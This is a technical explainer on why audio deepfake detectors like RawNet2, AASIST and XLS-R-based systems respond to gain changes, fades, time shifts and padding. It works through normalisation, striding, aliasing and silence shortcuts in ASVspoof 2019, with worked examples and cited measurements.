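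RawNet2 has another set of gates, called *feature-map scaling*. After each residual block (a group of convolutions with a connection that bypasses them), the network averages every channel over time and computes a gate y for each channel from the averages. It then replaces each value z with z·y + y. With z = 2 and a gate input of 2, y is 0.88 and the result is 2.64. If a gain of 0.1 shrinks both inputs tenfold, the result falls only to 0.66, a quarter of its former value, because y falls only to 0.55. The added y therefore makes up more of the result, so a quiet recording leaves the block with less contrast between its strong and weak moments.

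### The order of operations in RawNet2 and AASIST

Whether these effects matter depends on where they occur. In Tak and colleagues' RawNet2, the fixed filters come first, followed by max pooling over three positions, batch normalisation and Leaky ReLU. The filters and the pooling preserve the gain exactly, but the batch normalisation does not, so the features stop scaling with the volume at the third operation. Six residual blocks follow, each with two more batch normalisations and two convolutions, and then the GRU and the final layers. The network has thirteen batch normalisations in total, each with constants from training.

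A third-party copy of the code, hosted on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, follows nearly the same order. Its filters cannot have a bias, so the first step is purely linear. The code then takes absolute values before pooling, uses SELU after the first batch normalisation, and adds another normalisation before the GRU.

A filter that passes a band of frequencies produces a wave that swings evenly about zero, so its mean is close to zero and batch normalisation would have almost nothing to subtract. Once the code takes absolute values, every number is zero or positive, so the stored mean must be positive for any channel that carries sound. Max pooling would raise the mean even without this step, because it picks the largest of each three values. Both steps preserve a gain, but they create the stored offset that makes batch normalisation sensitive to it.

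AASIST begins in much the same way, with a bank of filters and six residual blocks. Jung and colleagues build each block from batch normalisation, a two-dimensional convolution, SELU and max pooling. A model card for the weights they released gives the input's sampling rate and window length but no level adjustment. It also defines the score as the bona fide output alone, before any conversion to a probability. A change of volume can therefore move the score across a fixed threshold even if both the bona fide and spoofed outputs change by the same proportion.

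After the residual blocks, AASIST represents frequency bands and stretches of time as *nodes*, each described by a list of numbers. To compute how strongly two nodes influence each other, the network multiplies their lists entry by entry. If a gain of 0.1 simply multiplied every number in these lists by 0.1, each product would shrink to a hundredth of its original size. The influence weights would then become more equal, because the functions that compute them give more similar weights when their inputs differ less.

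AASIST's first pooling layers also discard half of the frequency nodes and 30% of the time nodes, keeping those with the highest learned scores. A small change in features can reverse the order of two nodes on either side of the cutoff, so that later layers receive one instead of the other. A gradual change of volume can therefore cause an abrupt change in the detector's internal features.

### Normalisation that measures each recording

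*Layer normalisation* uses nearly the same formula as batch normalisation but computes μ and σ from the current input, in training and in use alike. A gain multiplies the value, the mean and the standard deviation by the same factor, which cancels:

(g·z − g·μ) / (g·σ) = (z − μ) / σ

In the earlier example, a gain of 0.1 would change the input to 0.2, the mean to 0.1 and the standard deviation to 0.1, and the output would still be 1. The gain g also cancels in *instance normalisation*, which calculates the mean and standard deviation for one channel at a time, usually across the whole recording, and in *group normalisation*, which calculates them for several channels together.

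The cancellation is complete only if the change of volume is still a pure rescaling when it reaches the normalisation. If the preceding convolution adds a bias b, a gain of g changes its output from z + b to g·z + b, and no single division can remove g from that. Normalising the waveform at the start avoids this problem.

The other limit comes from ε, a small constant in the formula that prevents division by zero. The layer divides by √(σ² + ε), and ε is commonly 0.00001. That is negligible inside a network where σ is near 1, but waveforms have much smaller values. For example, speech with a root-mean-square amplitude (the square root of its average power) of 0.05 is 26 dB below full scale. Reducing it by 20 dB lowers σ² to 0.000025, only two and a half times ε. The normalised waveform is then about 1.4 dB weaker than the normalised original, so the layer has cancelled most of the change.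 If the speech started at 0.01, the same reduction would leave a difference of 10 dB after normalisation, half of the original change.

### What pretrained encoders do with level

Pretrained speech models differ in where they normalise. The main version of wav2vec 2.0, by Baevski and colleagues, normalises the input waveform and applies layer normalisation after every convolution. The version trained on LibriSpeech, a collection of 960 hours of read English, does not normalise the waveform and instead normalises the output of the first convolutional layer.

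PyTorch's *Source code for torchaudio.pipelines._wav2vec2.impl*, part of a widely used software library, normalises the waveform before it reaches any of three sizes of XLS-R or the large version of WavLM, but not before it reaches the base version of wav2vec 2.0. The convolutions in that base model have no bias, so a change of volume only rescales the first layer's output. The group normalisation that follows can cancel this change almost as well as normalising the waveform would.

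This protection is weaker when a program submits several recordings together, because the function computes a single mean and variance for the entire batch. A gain applied to every recording still cancels, but a gain applied to only one mostly does not, because the other recordings largely determine the variance. A quiet clip can therefore reach XLS-R at a different level when processed with louder clips than when processed alone.

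Detectors built on XLS-R do not necessarily use this library. In a shared copy of the code for the combined XLS-R and AASIST detector, Tak loads the model with different software and passes it the waveform directly. That file has no step that adjusts the level, so any normalisation would have to happen earlier, in the code that prepares the audio. Tak and colleagues do not mention such a step in their description of the detector.

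Even without normalisation at the input, XLS-R partly cancels a change of volume. Its first convolution adds biases, and a layer normalisation then rescales the results at each time step. Most of the gain cancels where speech is strong, because the weighted sums are much larger than the biases, but where speech is weak the biases make up more of the total and the features change. A gain of 0.1 makes this happen in more of the recording. The stored averages in the AASIST part are applied later, to features that have already lost much of the change in level.

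Two XLS-R detectors with identical weights can respond differently to a change of volume if one normalises the waveform and the other does not, so the label "XLS-R detector" is not enough to predict how a system will respond.

### Constant offsets in spectral features

In a detector that starts from a spectrogram, the gain enters by a different route. The energy at each frequency f and frame t is |X(t, f)|², and a gain multiplies it by g². After a logarithm, the multiplication becomes an addition:

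10·log₁₀(g²·|X|²) = 10·log₁₀(|X|²) + 20·log₁₀(g)

A gain of 0.1 lowers every value in the spectrogram by 20 dB. The pattern stays the same because the differences between frequencies and between moments do not depend on the gain. Subtracting each frequency's average over the recording removes the offset.

Some features isolate the offset without any subtraction. The last step in computing LFCCs, a cosine transform across frequency bands, puts the offset from a constant gain entirely into the first coefficient. *The Equalizer* (Sadok, Girin and Alameda-Pineda, 2026) describes the same separation in classical speech processing, where one coefficient represents energy and the rest represent the shape of the spectrum. A detector that omits the first coefficient, or uses only changes from frame to frame, is therefore nearly insensitive to a constant gain.

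If the offset remains, its effect on a convolution depends on the sum of the filter's weights. A filter with weights −1 and +1 subtracts neighbouring values, so a constant offset cancels. A filter whose weights sum to 0.5 passes on half the offset. At a gain of 0.1, the offset is −20 dB, so the filter's output shifts by −10 dB. Batch normalisation with frozen statistics then scales that shift as it would any other change in the features.

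The offset also stops being constant near the *numerical floor*. Programs usually add a small number α before taking the logarithm, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. Choi and colleagues give 10⁻⁷ and 1 as examples of α. The table shows how far three spectrogram values fall at a gain of 0.1, with α = 10⁻⁷.

| Energy before the gain | Fall in the logarithmic value |
|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 20 dB |
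| 10⁻⁶ | 10 dB |
| 10⁻⁹ | 0.04 dB |

Strong sounds fall by the full 20 dB while faint ones barely change, so the edit reduces the contrast between speech and background. Mean subtraction cannot restore that contrast. The problem is worse with α = 1 if typical energies are far below 1, because log(1 + X) is then almost proportional to X, and a gain rescales the features instead of shifting them.

### Rounding and clipping

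So far the gain has been an exact multiplication, but digital audio only approximates this. A 16-bit file stores each sample as a whole number from −32,768 to 32,767. When an audio program multiplies a recording by 0.1 and saves it in this format, it rounds each result to a whole number. A sample of 1,234 becomes 123, and one of 7 becomes 1. All samples from −4 to 4 become 0, so very faint background noise may turn into digital silence.

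The recording now covers a tenth of its former range, so it loses log₂(10), or about 3.3, bits of precision. For speech with a root-mean-square amplitude of 0.05, the rounding error was about 75 dB weaker than the speech and is now about 55 dB weaker. Turning the volume back up raises the speech and the error together, so it does not recover the lost detail. Listeners will rarely notice an error this small, but it might change the output of a detector that relies on faint high frequencies or on the background between words.

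Rounding matters much less if the program multiplies the samples as 32-bit floating-point numbers and passes them directly to the network. The step size in that format varies with the size of each number, so quiet samples keep about the same relative precision as loud ones. Two tests at the same gain may therefore give a detector slightly different inputs, depending on whether the researchers saved the edited audio before running the detector.

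Gains above 1 can cause *clipping*, the flattening of peaks that exceed full scale. A full-scale tone with a gain of 1.5 spends 54% of its time at the limit. Clipping also creates new frequencies. At the same gain, a 1 kHz tone acquires a component at 3 kHz, about 16 dB weaker than the tone. Later normalisation cannot restore the original waveform, because peaks of different heights have been cut to the same level. A detector that responds to clipped speech may be responding to this distortion rather than to the higher volume.

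### Fades and changing levels

A fade replaces the constant g with a gain that varies over the recording:

y[n] = g[n]·x[n]

Wu and colleagues used five fade shapes: linear, logarithmic, exponential and two based on sine curves. Over a short stretch of audio, each behaves much like a constant gain. In a linear fade over 32,000 samples, the gain changes by 0.4% of full level across the 129 samples of a RawNet2 filter. The filter's output is therefore almost exactly g[n] times its output for the unfaded audio.

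The layers with stored constants then respond differently in different parts of the clip. Suppose the level rises linearly for two seconds and then falls linearly for two, and the batch-normalised unit from the earlier example would otherwise have a steady input of 2. The unit is active only while g[n] exceeds 0.5, from the end of the first second to the end of the third, and the ReLU outputs zero for the other half of the clip. Layers that average over time therefore receive less evidence, and layers that track changes over time receive a rise and fall that was not in the speech.

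Normalising the whole waveform does not undo the fade. If the original speech keeps a roughly steady level, the fade reduces its average power to a third, and normalisation multiplies the result by √3. The middle of the clip is then 4.8 dB stronger than in the normalised original, while the ends are still weaker. In a logarithmic spectrogram, the fade adds a time-varying offset of 20·log₁₀(g[n]), and subtracting an average over time removes only the average of that offset.

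Normalising over short stretches works better. In XLS-R, the layer normalisation after each convolution handles every time step separately, so it can adapt as the level changes. This normalisation fails near the beginning and end of the fade, where the speech is so weak that the biases and the small constant ε dominate.

*Amplitude modulation* is a gain that rises and falls repeatedly, such as g[n] = 1 + 0.5·cos(2πmn/16,000), where m is the number of cycles per second. Applying this gain to a 1 kHz tone adds two weaker tones at 1,000 − m and 1,000 + m hertz, each 12 dB below the original. With m = 4, the new tones are too close to the original for a spectrogram with 25-millisecond frames to separate, so it shows a single tone whose level changes slowly. With m = 100, they lie at 900 and 1,100 Hz, far enough away to appear as a change in the sound's spectrum. A time-varying gain therefore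 counts as a change of volume only if it varies slowly.

### Measurements on neural codecs

Sadok and colleagues measured how a gain changes the internal features of *neural codecs*, which are trained networks that compress audio for storage or transmission. A codec's encoder, like the front of a detector, turns a waveform into a sequence of vectors. The codec then replaces each vector with one or more entries from a numbered list, called a codebook, and a decoder reconstructs the sound from those entries.

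One study changed the level of 162 minutes of LibriSpeech recordings in steps from −12 to +12 dB, which corresponds to gains from 0.25 to about 4. For three codecs (BigCodec, DAC and SpeechTokenizer), it compared each encoder output vector with the one from the unedited recording. If an encoder only rescaled its input, a gain of g would multiply each vector's length by g and leave its direction unchanged.

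None of the three encoders behaved that way. In BigCodec and SpeechTokenizer, the average vector length grew with the gain, but not in proportion to it. In DAC, it shrank as the gain rose. The vectors' direction also changed, which Sadok and colleagues measured with cosine similarity (1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles). For BigCodec, the similarity fell to 0.5 at −12 dB and 0.4 at +12 dB, which correspond to angles of about 60 and 66 degrees. DAC's direction also changed substantially, while SpeechTokenizer's changed less. Sadok and colleagues suggest that SpeechTokenizer's changed less because part of it was trained to match features from HuBERT, a speech model whose features mostly reflect the sounds being spoken.

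A volume change of only 4 dB in either direction gave 55% to 85% of frames a different codebook entry, depending on the codec. This is partly because a vector near the boundary between two entries can switch from one to the other after a tiny movement. The share of frames that switched therefore exaggerates how far the features moved, and the cosine similarities are a better measure.

Sadok and colleagues also retrained several codecs on ordinary speech and tested them at different levels using PESQ, an automatic measure of speech quality on which higher is better. EnCodec's score fell from 2.61 at the training level to 2.36 at −12 dB and 2.18 at +12 dB. BigCodec's scores at the same levels were 2.20, 2.08 and 1.35, so a network can tolerate a reduction in level much better than an equal increase. Versions that received audio with its level equalised in short frames had nearly constant scores.

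These measurements do not give the error rate of any deepfake detector. A codec must reproduce the volume of a recording, so its features must carry information about it, whereas a detector could discard that information. However, the codecs did not need to mix volume with everything else, since they could have represented it by the length of the feature vectors alone.

A normalising step can come too late to remove the effect of a change in volume. DAC rescales its vectors to unit length just before choosing codes, yet its codes still changed with the gain. The encoder's nonlinear functions and biases had already turned the difference in level into a difference in direction, which rescaling the length cannot remove.

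## How a time shift passes through a detector

A time shift changes a detector's output mainly because some layers skip positions and because the input window has edges. The biases and stored averages that make a network respond to volume do not make it respond to a shift, because a layer adds the same bias, and batch normalisation subtracts the same stored mean, at every position in the window.

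### Convolution and averaging without strides

A convolution with a stride of one computes an output at every position using the same weights, so delaying the input delays the output by the same amount. The table shows a short signal passing through a filter that subtracts the previous sample from the current one, then through a ReLU.

| Step | Original | One sample later |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 0, 0, 3, 5, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 3, 5, 0, 0 |
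| After the filter | 0, 0, 3, 2, −5, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 3, 2, −5, 0 |
| After ReLU | 0, 0, 3, 2, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 3, 2, 0, 0 |
| Average over time | 0.71 | 0.71 |

The convolution and the ReLU are equivariant to the shift, so the delayed response contains the same values in new places. The average at the end is invariant to the shift because it doesn't depend on where those values are. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, prove this for any network whose strides are all one. The result doesn't depend on training, so it holds even for sounds unlike anything in the training data. Kunihiko Fukushima made the same claim in the 1980s for his neocognitron, an ancestor of today's convolutional networks.

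The proof assumes that nothing enters or leaves at the edges. This holds in the table because zeros surround the signal. With real speech, a zero-filled or re-cropped shift changes what is in the window, and so changes the average. A circular shift keeps every sample, but the result is exact only if the filter also wraps from the end to the beginning. *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (Zhang, 2019) used circular shifts and wrapped filters in some image experiments so that any remaining change had to come from the layers.

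### Strides and aliasing

Evaluating every position in every layer takes a lot of computation when the input has 64,000 samples, so nearly all networks use strides above one. The repeating sequence 0, 1, 0, −1, which is a 4 kHz tone at a 16 kHz sampling rate, shows how this can go wrong. Suppose a layer keeps every fourth sample, starting with the first.

| Delay in samples | Sequence | Every fourth sample |
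|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 1, 0, −1, 0, 1, 0, −1 | 0, 0 |
| 1 | −1, 0, 1, 0, −1, 0, 1, 0 | −1, −1 |
| 2 | 0, −1, 0, 1, 0, −1, 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| 3 | 1, 0, −1, 0, 1, 0, −1, 0 | 1, 1 |

The tone has become a constant whose value depends on a shift of a sixteenth of a millisecond. Averaging over time no longer removes the effect of the shift. The full sequence averages zero at every delay, but the samples that the layer keeps average 0, −1, 0 or 1, depending on the delay.

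This is *aliasing*, in which a variation too fast for the new sampling rate shows up as a slower one. Keeping every fourth sample leaves 4,000 samples per second, which can represent frequencies only up to 2 kHz. The 4 kHz tone becomes a constant, and a 3.9 kHz tone would become a 100 Hz wave. Aliasing also makes wheels in films seem to spin backwards.

Max pooling has the same weakness. Pooling the sequence 0, 1, 1, 0 in pairs gives 1, 1. Delaying the sequence by one sample makes it 0, 0, 1, 1, and pooling then gives 0, 1, which halves the total. Zhang explains this by splitting max pooling into two steps. The first takes the maximum of each sample and its right-hand neighbour (wrapping at the end). This gives 1, 1, 1, 0 for the original and 0, 1, 1, 1 for the delayed version, which is the same pattern one place later. The second step discards every second value, and only this step breaks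 the equivariance. Smoothing the values before discarding any, known as anti-aliasing, reduces the problem.

Some strides do no harm, because the responses they sample are already smooth. Suppose a filter gives a response of 1 at a single position and 0 elsewhere. If the next layer keeps every second position, the total is 1 or 0, depending on where the response falls. If the response is instead 0.5, 1, 0.5 over three positions, the layer keeps either the 1 or the two halves, and the total is 1 both times. Azulay and Weiss prove that a shift leaves the total unchanged whenever the response contains no frequency above half the new sampling rate. Each discarded value is then a fixed weighted sum of the kept ones, so the sum over the kept positions is proportional to the sum over all positions. A shift doesn't change the sum over all positions, so the average of the kept values stays the same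 even though the individual values change.

Networks are rarely designed to meet that condition. Taking an absolute value or applying a ReLU puts sharp corners into a smooth wave, which adds high frequencies. The public copy of RawNet2's code takes absolute values just before its first pooling step, which reduces every three positions to one. This leaves 5,333 values per second, which can represent frequencies only up to about 2.7 kHz. Taking the absolute value of a 3 kHz wave doubles its frequency to 6 kHz, well above that limit.

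The best-known measurements come from images. When Azulay and Weiss moved the crop of a photograph by one pixel, the top label changed for 6% to 7% of photographs in three networks from the PyTorch library. When they shrank each photograph, placed it on a black background and moved it by one pixel, the top label changed for 18% to 20%. Labels based on deeper layers, which come after more strides, were less stable. Audio networks can be similarly fragile. Fonseca, Ferraro and Serra (2021) found in *Improving Sound Event Classification by Increasing Shift Invariance in Convolutional Neural Networks* that a 10-millisecond shift changed the top label of a network for everyday sounds 18% of the time.

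A time shift probably affects speech detectors less if they average over a long window. A voice at 120 Hz produces up to 480 vocal cord pulses in four seconds, and they fall at many different points relative to the positions that a layer keeps. A shift moves each pulse to a new point, but the mixture of points stays roughly the same, so many of the individual changes cancel in the average. This cancellation doesn't occur for an isolated click or for a tone that repeats in step with the stride.

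### Fractional lag

A layer with stride s turns a delay of n samples into a delay of n/s positions. If n is a multiple of s, the layer produces the same values n/s positions later. Otherwise the delay is fractional, and the layer computes values at points between those it computed for the original audio.

Caillon and Esling (2022), in *Streamable Neural Audio Synthesis with Non-Causal Convolutions*, met this problem while adapting a sound-generating network to live audio. Their method moves the padding in each layer from the end of the signal to the beginning, which delays everything that follows. They then add just enough delay to make the total a multiple of the next stride. For example, a delay of 6 samples before a stride of 4 needs 2 more. The live version then produced exactly the same output as the original network. A detector can't correct a shifted recording this way because the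 size of the shift is unknown.

In a network with several strided layers, the lag shrinks at each one. Baevski and colleagues give the strides of wav2vec 2.0's convolutional layers as 5, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 and 2. The table shows the lag after each layer.

| After layer | Shift of 8 samples (0.5 ms) | Shift of 160 samples (10 ms) | Shift of 320 samples (20 ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 32 | 64 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 16 | 32 |
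| 3 | 0.4 | 8 | 16 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 4 | 8 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 2 | 4 |
| 6 | 0.05 | 1 | 2 |
| 7 | 0.025 | 0.5 | 1 |

A shift of 320 samples moves every output vector by one place. A shift of 160 samples moves the vectors by a whole number of places in each of the first six layers, but by half a place in the seventh, so each new output vector covers a stretch of audio centred halfway between those of two old ones. A shift of 8 samples moves the vectors by a fractional number of places from the first layer on. It doesn't necessarily do more damage, because the audio under each vector has moved by only half a millisecond.

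The filters in the first five layers are wider than their strides, so neighbouring outputs share some of their input. The last two layers have filters two positions wide and a stride of two, so they process their inputs in separate pairs, as in the max-pooling example. A 160-sample shift changes which outputs of the sixth layer the seventh layer pairs. *Comparative Analysis of the wav2vec 2.0 Feature Extractor* (2023) removed the seventh layer to compare the extractor with other front ends. This gives a vector every 10 milliseconds, so a 160-sample shift is a whole step.

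The three shifts that Wu and colleagues tested are exactly 5, 50 and 100 times 320 samples. In a detector built on wav2vec 2.0 or XLS-R, these shifts would all line up with the output vectors. To test the effect of fractional lag at that stage, researchers would need a shift that isn't a multiple of 320, such as 1,700 samples.

AASIST's encoder has one pooling step after the filters and one in each of its six residual blocks. If each covers three time positions, like the first pooling in RawNet2, the encoder's total stride is 3⁷, or 2,187 samples. That is about 137 milliseconds, nearly seven times the step of wav2vec 2.0. The three shifts that Wu and colleagues chose then become lags of 0.7, 7.3 and 14.6 positions, none of which is a whole number. Yet these shifts had little effect on AASIST's errors, so a fractional lag at the end of the encoder evidently doesn't have to change many decisions.

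### Spectrogram hops and phase

A spectrogram also has a stride, called the *hop*, the distance between the starts of successive frames. A common choice is a hop of 160 samples with frames of 400 samples. A shift by a whole number of hops moves the columns of the spectrogram sideways, and any other shift cuts the speech into different frames.

For steady sounds this hardly matters. At each frequency, the program multiplies the frame by a cosine wave and by a sine wave, and adds the squares of the two results. If a tone has phase φ relative to the start of the frame, the results are proportional to cos φ and sin φ, and

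cos²φ + sin²φ = 1

whatever the shift. Brief sounds are less stable. Frames usually fade to zero at both ends, so a click counts fully in the centre of a frame and barely at the edge. With the common Hann window, a click at the centre of one frame produces one strong column. A delay of 80 samples, half a hop, places it between two frames and produces two columns, each 3.7 dB weaker. The sharp onset of a *t* or a *k* behaves partly like a click, so its columns can change while those of a long vowel stay the same.

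Learned filters do not come in matched pairs, as the sines and cosines behind a spectrogram do. Zhu, Engel and Hannun (2016), in *Learning Multiscale Features Directly From Waveforms*, investigated how much this harms speech recognition. They trained the same network several times on 2,400 hours of speech, changing only its first stage. One version used a spectrogram with a 10-millisecond hop. The others used 161 learned filters, each 20 milliseconds long, at strides from 10 milliseconds down to half a millisecond. Max pooling then reduced each first stage's output to one vector per 20 milliseconds, so the later layers always received the same amount of data.

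| First stage | Stride | Words wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Spectrogram | 10 ms | 28.10% |
| Learned filters | 10 ms | 32.31% |
| Learned filters | 5 ms | 29.35% |
| Learned filters | 2 ms | 26.90% |
| Learned filters | 1 ms | 26.35% |
| Learned filters | 0.5 ms | 26.13% |

At a 10-millisecond stride, the learned filters did worse than the spectrogram, probably because, as Zhu and colleagues suggest, they had to represent phase as well as frequency. A filter tuned to 1 kHz produces a 1 kHz wave, and ten whole cycles pass between outputs, so every output falls at the same phase of the wave. A shift of four samples can therefore take all the outputs from the maximum to zero. At a stride of half a millisecond, the pooling step picks the largest of 40 values, and one of them is usually near a peak.

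The experiment supports the explanation but does not isolate the effect of phase, because a smaller stride also preserves timing detail. It also measured word errors on unshifted speech rather than the stability of the features. The experiment is ten years old, and RawNet2 and AASIST compute their filters at every sample, which avoids the problem in the first layer but not in the pooling that follows.

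### Position and order in the later layers

After the strided layers, a pretrained speech model passes its vectors to a transformer, which relates them to one another through an operation called attention. By default, attention does not use the order of the vectors, so reordering the inputs would only reorder the outputs and leave their average unchanged. Designers therefore add information about position, and how they add it determines whether a time shift affects the output.

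The simplest method is an *absolute* positional encoding, a fixed or learned list of numbers for each place in the sequence, which the network adds to the vector there. A shift moves the speech to places with different encodings. Suppose one entry of a vector is 2, and the corresponding entries of the encodings for places 10 and 11 are 0.3 and −0.1. The sum is 2.3 at place 10 and 1.9 at place 11. Even a shift by a whole number of vectors therefore changes the input to the transformer.

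In wav2vec 2.0 the positional encoding is a convolution over the vectors with a stride of one, so in the middle of a long recording it moves with the speech. But the filter is 128 vectors wide. According to *Fine-tuning wav2vec2 for speaker recognition* (2021), the convolution widens the audio behind each vector from 20 milliseconds to 2.5 seconds and pads the sequence with 64 zeros at each end. A four-second window has only about 200 vectors, and the filter overlaps the padding for nearly two thirds of them. For those vectors, the encoding varies with the distance to the nearest edge, even though it is meant to be relative.

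WavLM also builds a relative position bias into attention, according to *Self-Supervised Models for Phoneme Recognition* (2025). This bias depends on the distance between two vectors in the sequence, which does not change when a shift moves both.

There is some evidence that position affects the features of these models enough to matter. In *Position-invariant Fine-tuning of Speech Enhancement Models with Self-supervised Speech Representations*, Meghanani and Hain (2026) trained a noise-removal network by comparing the HuBERT features of its output with those of clean speech, vector by vector. HuBERT is a close relative of wav2vec 2.0. They argue that the two sets of features can match partly because the vectors occupy the same positions. To prevent this, they shifted the clean speech by a random multiple of 320 samples and removed the extra vectors before comparing. Word errors in unfamiliar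 noise fell only from 9.19% to 9.11%, and errors in recognising speech sounds did not fall at all. They suspect that the zeros they used as padding disturbed the features. A different method, which varied the speed of the clean speech and matched the two sequences flexibly, reduced word errors to 9.06% and reached the original method's final accuracy in about 60,000 training steps instead of 200,000. The faster training is better evidence that position had been interfering with training, although changing the speed also alters much besides position.

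Recurrent layers such as RawNet2's GRU depend on order by design. A classifier that uses only the GRU's final memory gives the most weight to the end of the window. With strides that multiply to 2,187, a four-second window is reduced to 29 steps. If the gate keeps 88% of the old memory at each step, as in the earlier example, a circular shift of half the window moves the last step about 14 places earlier and reduces its influence to 17% of what it was. Speech from the middle of the clip moves to the end, so the detector weighs the same words and voice differently.

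AASIST is at the other extreme because the order of the nodes after its encoder has no meaning, and attention alone defines how they relate, according to Jung and colleagues. The network builds its frequency nodes by taking the largest absolute value over all times, which is the same whatever their order. The last layers combine the nodes by taking maxima and averages. Swapping the halves of a sentence therefore changes little in this part of the network except near the join and the ends. This may be one reason AASIST tolerated two-second shifts in the tests by Wu and colleagues.

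### What enters a four-second window

All of this assumes that the shifted window contains the same speech. AASIST, for example, takes 64,600 samples, just over four seconds. If the recording is longer, a shift can change which part the detector receives. Moving the crop by 1,600 samples replaces about 2.5% of the window, moving it by 16,000 replaces about 25%, and moving it by 32,000 replaces about half. After a shift that large, comparing the two scores is much like comparing scores for two different recordings of the same speaker. If a synthetic voice has one audible glitch in its fifth second, a detector that takes the first 64,600 samples doesn't receive the glitch unless the crop moves one or two seconds later.

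Shorter recordings raise a different problem because many systems repeat them to fill the window, and the same shift can give a detector different inputs depending on whether it comes before or after the repetition. With a three-second clip of 48,000 samples, the program copies the first 16,600 samples to the end. The opening second then appears twice, and the end of the clip meets its beginning in a join at sample 48,000. Shifting the clip circularly by one second before filling the window moves its last second to the front, so that second appears twice instead. The window then contains two joins, at samples 16,000 and 64,000. A shift of 17,000 samples would leave only one, because the later join would fall outside the window. If the program fills the window first and then shifts it, the opening second still appears twice.

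The join may leave a trace. If the clip ends on a sample of 0.2 and begins on one of −0.1, the waveform drops by 0.3 between neighbouring samples. This sudden jump contains energy at all frequencies, so it appears in a spectrogram as a thin vertical line and may sound like a click. Caillon and Esling describe the same kind of fault in generated sound. When a convolutional network processes live audio in separate blocks, each with its own padding, it produces clicks where the blocks meet. If both ends of a clip are nearly silent, the jump is tiny, but the background noise may still change character at the join.

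How much a join affects the score depends on how the detector combines information over time. In wav2vec 2.0, successive vectors overlap only slightly in the audio they cover, so a join falls within one or two vectors out of about 200. In a plain average, those would carry at most 1% of the weight, although attention can spread their influence to the other vectors. But if the detector takes a maximum over time and the join produces the largest value for some frequency, that one value represents the whole window. AASIST takes maxima of this kind, and Tak and colleagues describe the same operation in their work combining AASIST with XLS-R.

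### Shift measurements in *AaSP*

Few audio studies directly measure how internal features respond to small shifts. Yamamoto and Okusa (2025), in *AaSP*, did so for transformers trained on spectrograms of general audio without labels. These networks cut the spectrogram into patches 16 frequency bands high and 16 frames wide. With a hop of 10 milliseconds, each set of patches covers 160 milliseconds, which gives 6.25 sets per second. At that rate, a sequence of single numbers can represent changes in loudness only up to about 3 per second, which is slower than the four or five syllables people speak each second.

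The network can still preserve the detail in the syllables, because it turns the 256 values in each patch into a vector of 768 numbers. But the same syllable gives a different vector when it starts at the left edge of a patch than when it starts in the middle, and the design doesn't require later layers to treat the two vectors alike.

Yamamoto and Okusa took ten-second YouTube clips from the large AudioSet collection, shifted them circularly by 10 to 160 milliseconds, and compared the network's summary vector for each clip before and after the shift. They define *drift* as one minus the cosine similarity, so a drift of 0 means the vector's direction did not change. They tested the existing training method EAT and their own, AaSP, each with ordinary patches and with modified patches that add features from rapid changes in loudness. The table gives the average drift in thousandths.

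| Network | 10 ms | 20 ms | 40 ms | 80 ms | 160 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAT, ordinary patches | 0.7 | 1.3 | 2.4 | 3.6 | 1.0 |
| EAT, modified patches | 1.1 | 2.1 | 3.3 | 3.8 | 1.7 |
| AaSP, ordinary patches | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| AaSP, modified patches | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 1.4 |

In all four networks the drift grows as the shift lengthens to 80 milliseconds, which is half a patch, and falls again at 160, a whole patch. Fractional lag predicts this drop. If the networks just responded more to longer shifts, the drift would be largest in the last column. It doesn't return to zero at 160 milliseconds, presumably because the networks use absolute positional encodings and because a circular shift moves some sound from the end of the clip to the start.

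The drifts are small on average, as 3.6 thousandths corresponds to an angle of about 5 degrees between the two vectors, but they vary widely. For EAT with ordinary patches at 80 milliseconds, the standard deviation is 12.6 thousandths, more than three times the average. Since drift can't be negative, most clips must have moved very little and a few much more. A detector with similar features would then keep its decision for nearly every shifted recording and occasionally change it for one whose score was already close to the threshold.

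Yamamoto and Okusa caution that the test gives only indirect evidence of aliasing. Lower drift could come from training that encourages stable features in general. Their results suggest this, since the modified patches reduced drift only in combination with the AaSP training and increased it in EAT. All five shifts are also whole multiples of the 10-millisecond hop, so the test covers the effect of the patches but not of the frames beneath them. The networks were trained to recognise sounds such as dogs and guitars, not to tell real speech from fake. A detector that relies on faint, brief traces of synthesis might drift more than these networks did, or it might have learned to ignore this kind of change.

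## Silence, padding and recording level as cues in training data

Stored constants, strides and window edges explain why an edit changes a detector's score, but not whether the score will rise or fall. That can depend on the training data. If the genuine and spoofed recordings in a training set differ in some accidental property, such as the length of the silence before the first word, the network will learn to use it. An edit that changes this property then pushes the score towards one class. Researchers call such a cue a *shortcut* because it separates the classes in one collection by accident and may be useless in a collection assembled differently.

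Suppose that 80% of the genuine clips in a training set begin with a long silence, but only 10% of the spoofed ones do. A detector that weighs evidence correctly for that set adds ln(0.8/0.1), or about 2.1, to its score when a clip begins with a long silence, and ln(0.2/0.9), or about −1.5, when it doesn't. A spoofed clip with no opening silence whose other features contribute −1.5 therefore scores −3, which corresponds to a 5% probability of being genuine. Adding a long silence to the start raises the score to 0.6 and the probability to 64%. Trimming the opening silence from a genuine clip whose other features contribute +1.5 lowers its probability from 97% to 50%.

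### Silence in ASVspoof 2019

Something close to this example occurred in ASVspoof 2019, the field's main training set. In *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden*, Müller, Dieckmann and colleagues (2021) noticed that its genuine recordings had much longer silences at both ends than most of the spoofed ones. They explained that a person at a microphone starts speaking a moment after the recording begins, whereas developers of text-to-speech systems usually trim the silence from their training recordings, so their systems produce speech that starts almost at once.

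To measure how informative this was, they trained a small network on only the duration of each clip's leading silence. It had an EER of 15.12% on the evaluation set, compared with 50% for guessing. They then trained three larger networks on spectrograms, with and without the silence. In some runs, the networks received a random 2.4-second slice of each clip instead of the whole, so the silence was only sometimes present. The table gives the EERs on the evaluation set.

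| Network | Whole clip | Random slice | Whole clip, trimmed | Random slice, trimmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual network | 5.87% | 24.68% | 27.23% | 29.13% |
| Convolutional and recurrent | 7.48% | 20.02% | 26.27% | 25.47% |
| Recurrent (LSTM) | 8.33% | 19.05% | 27.28% | 25.62% |

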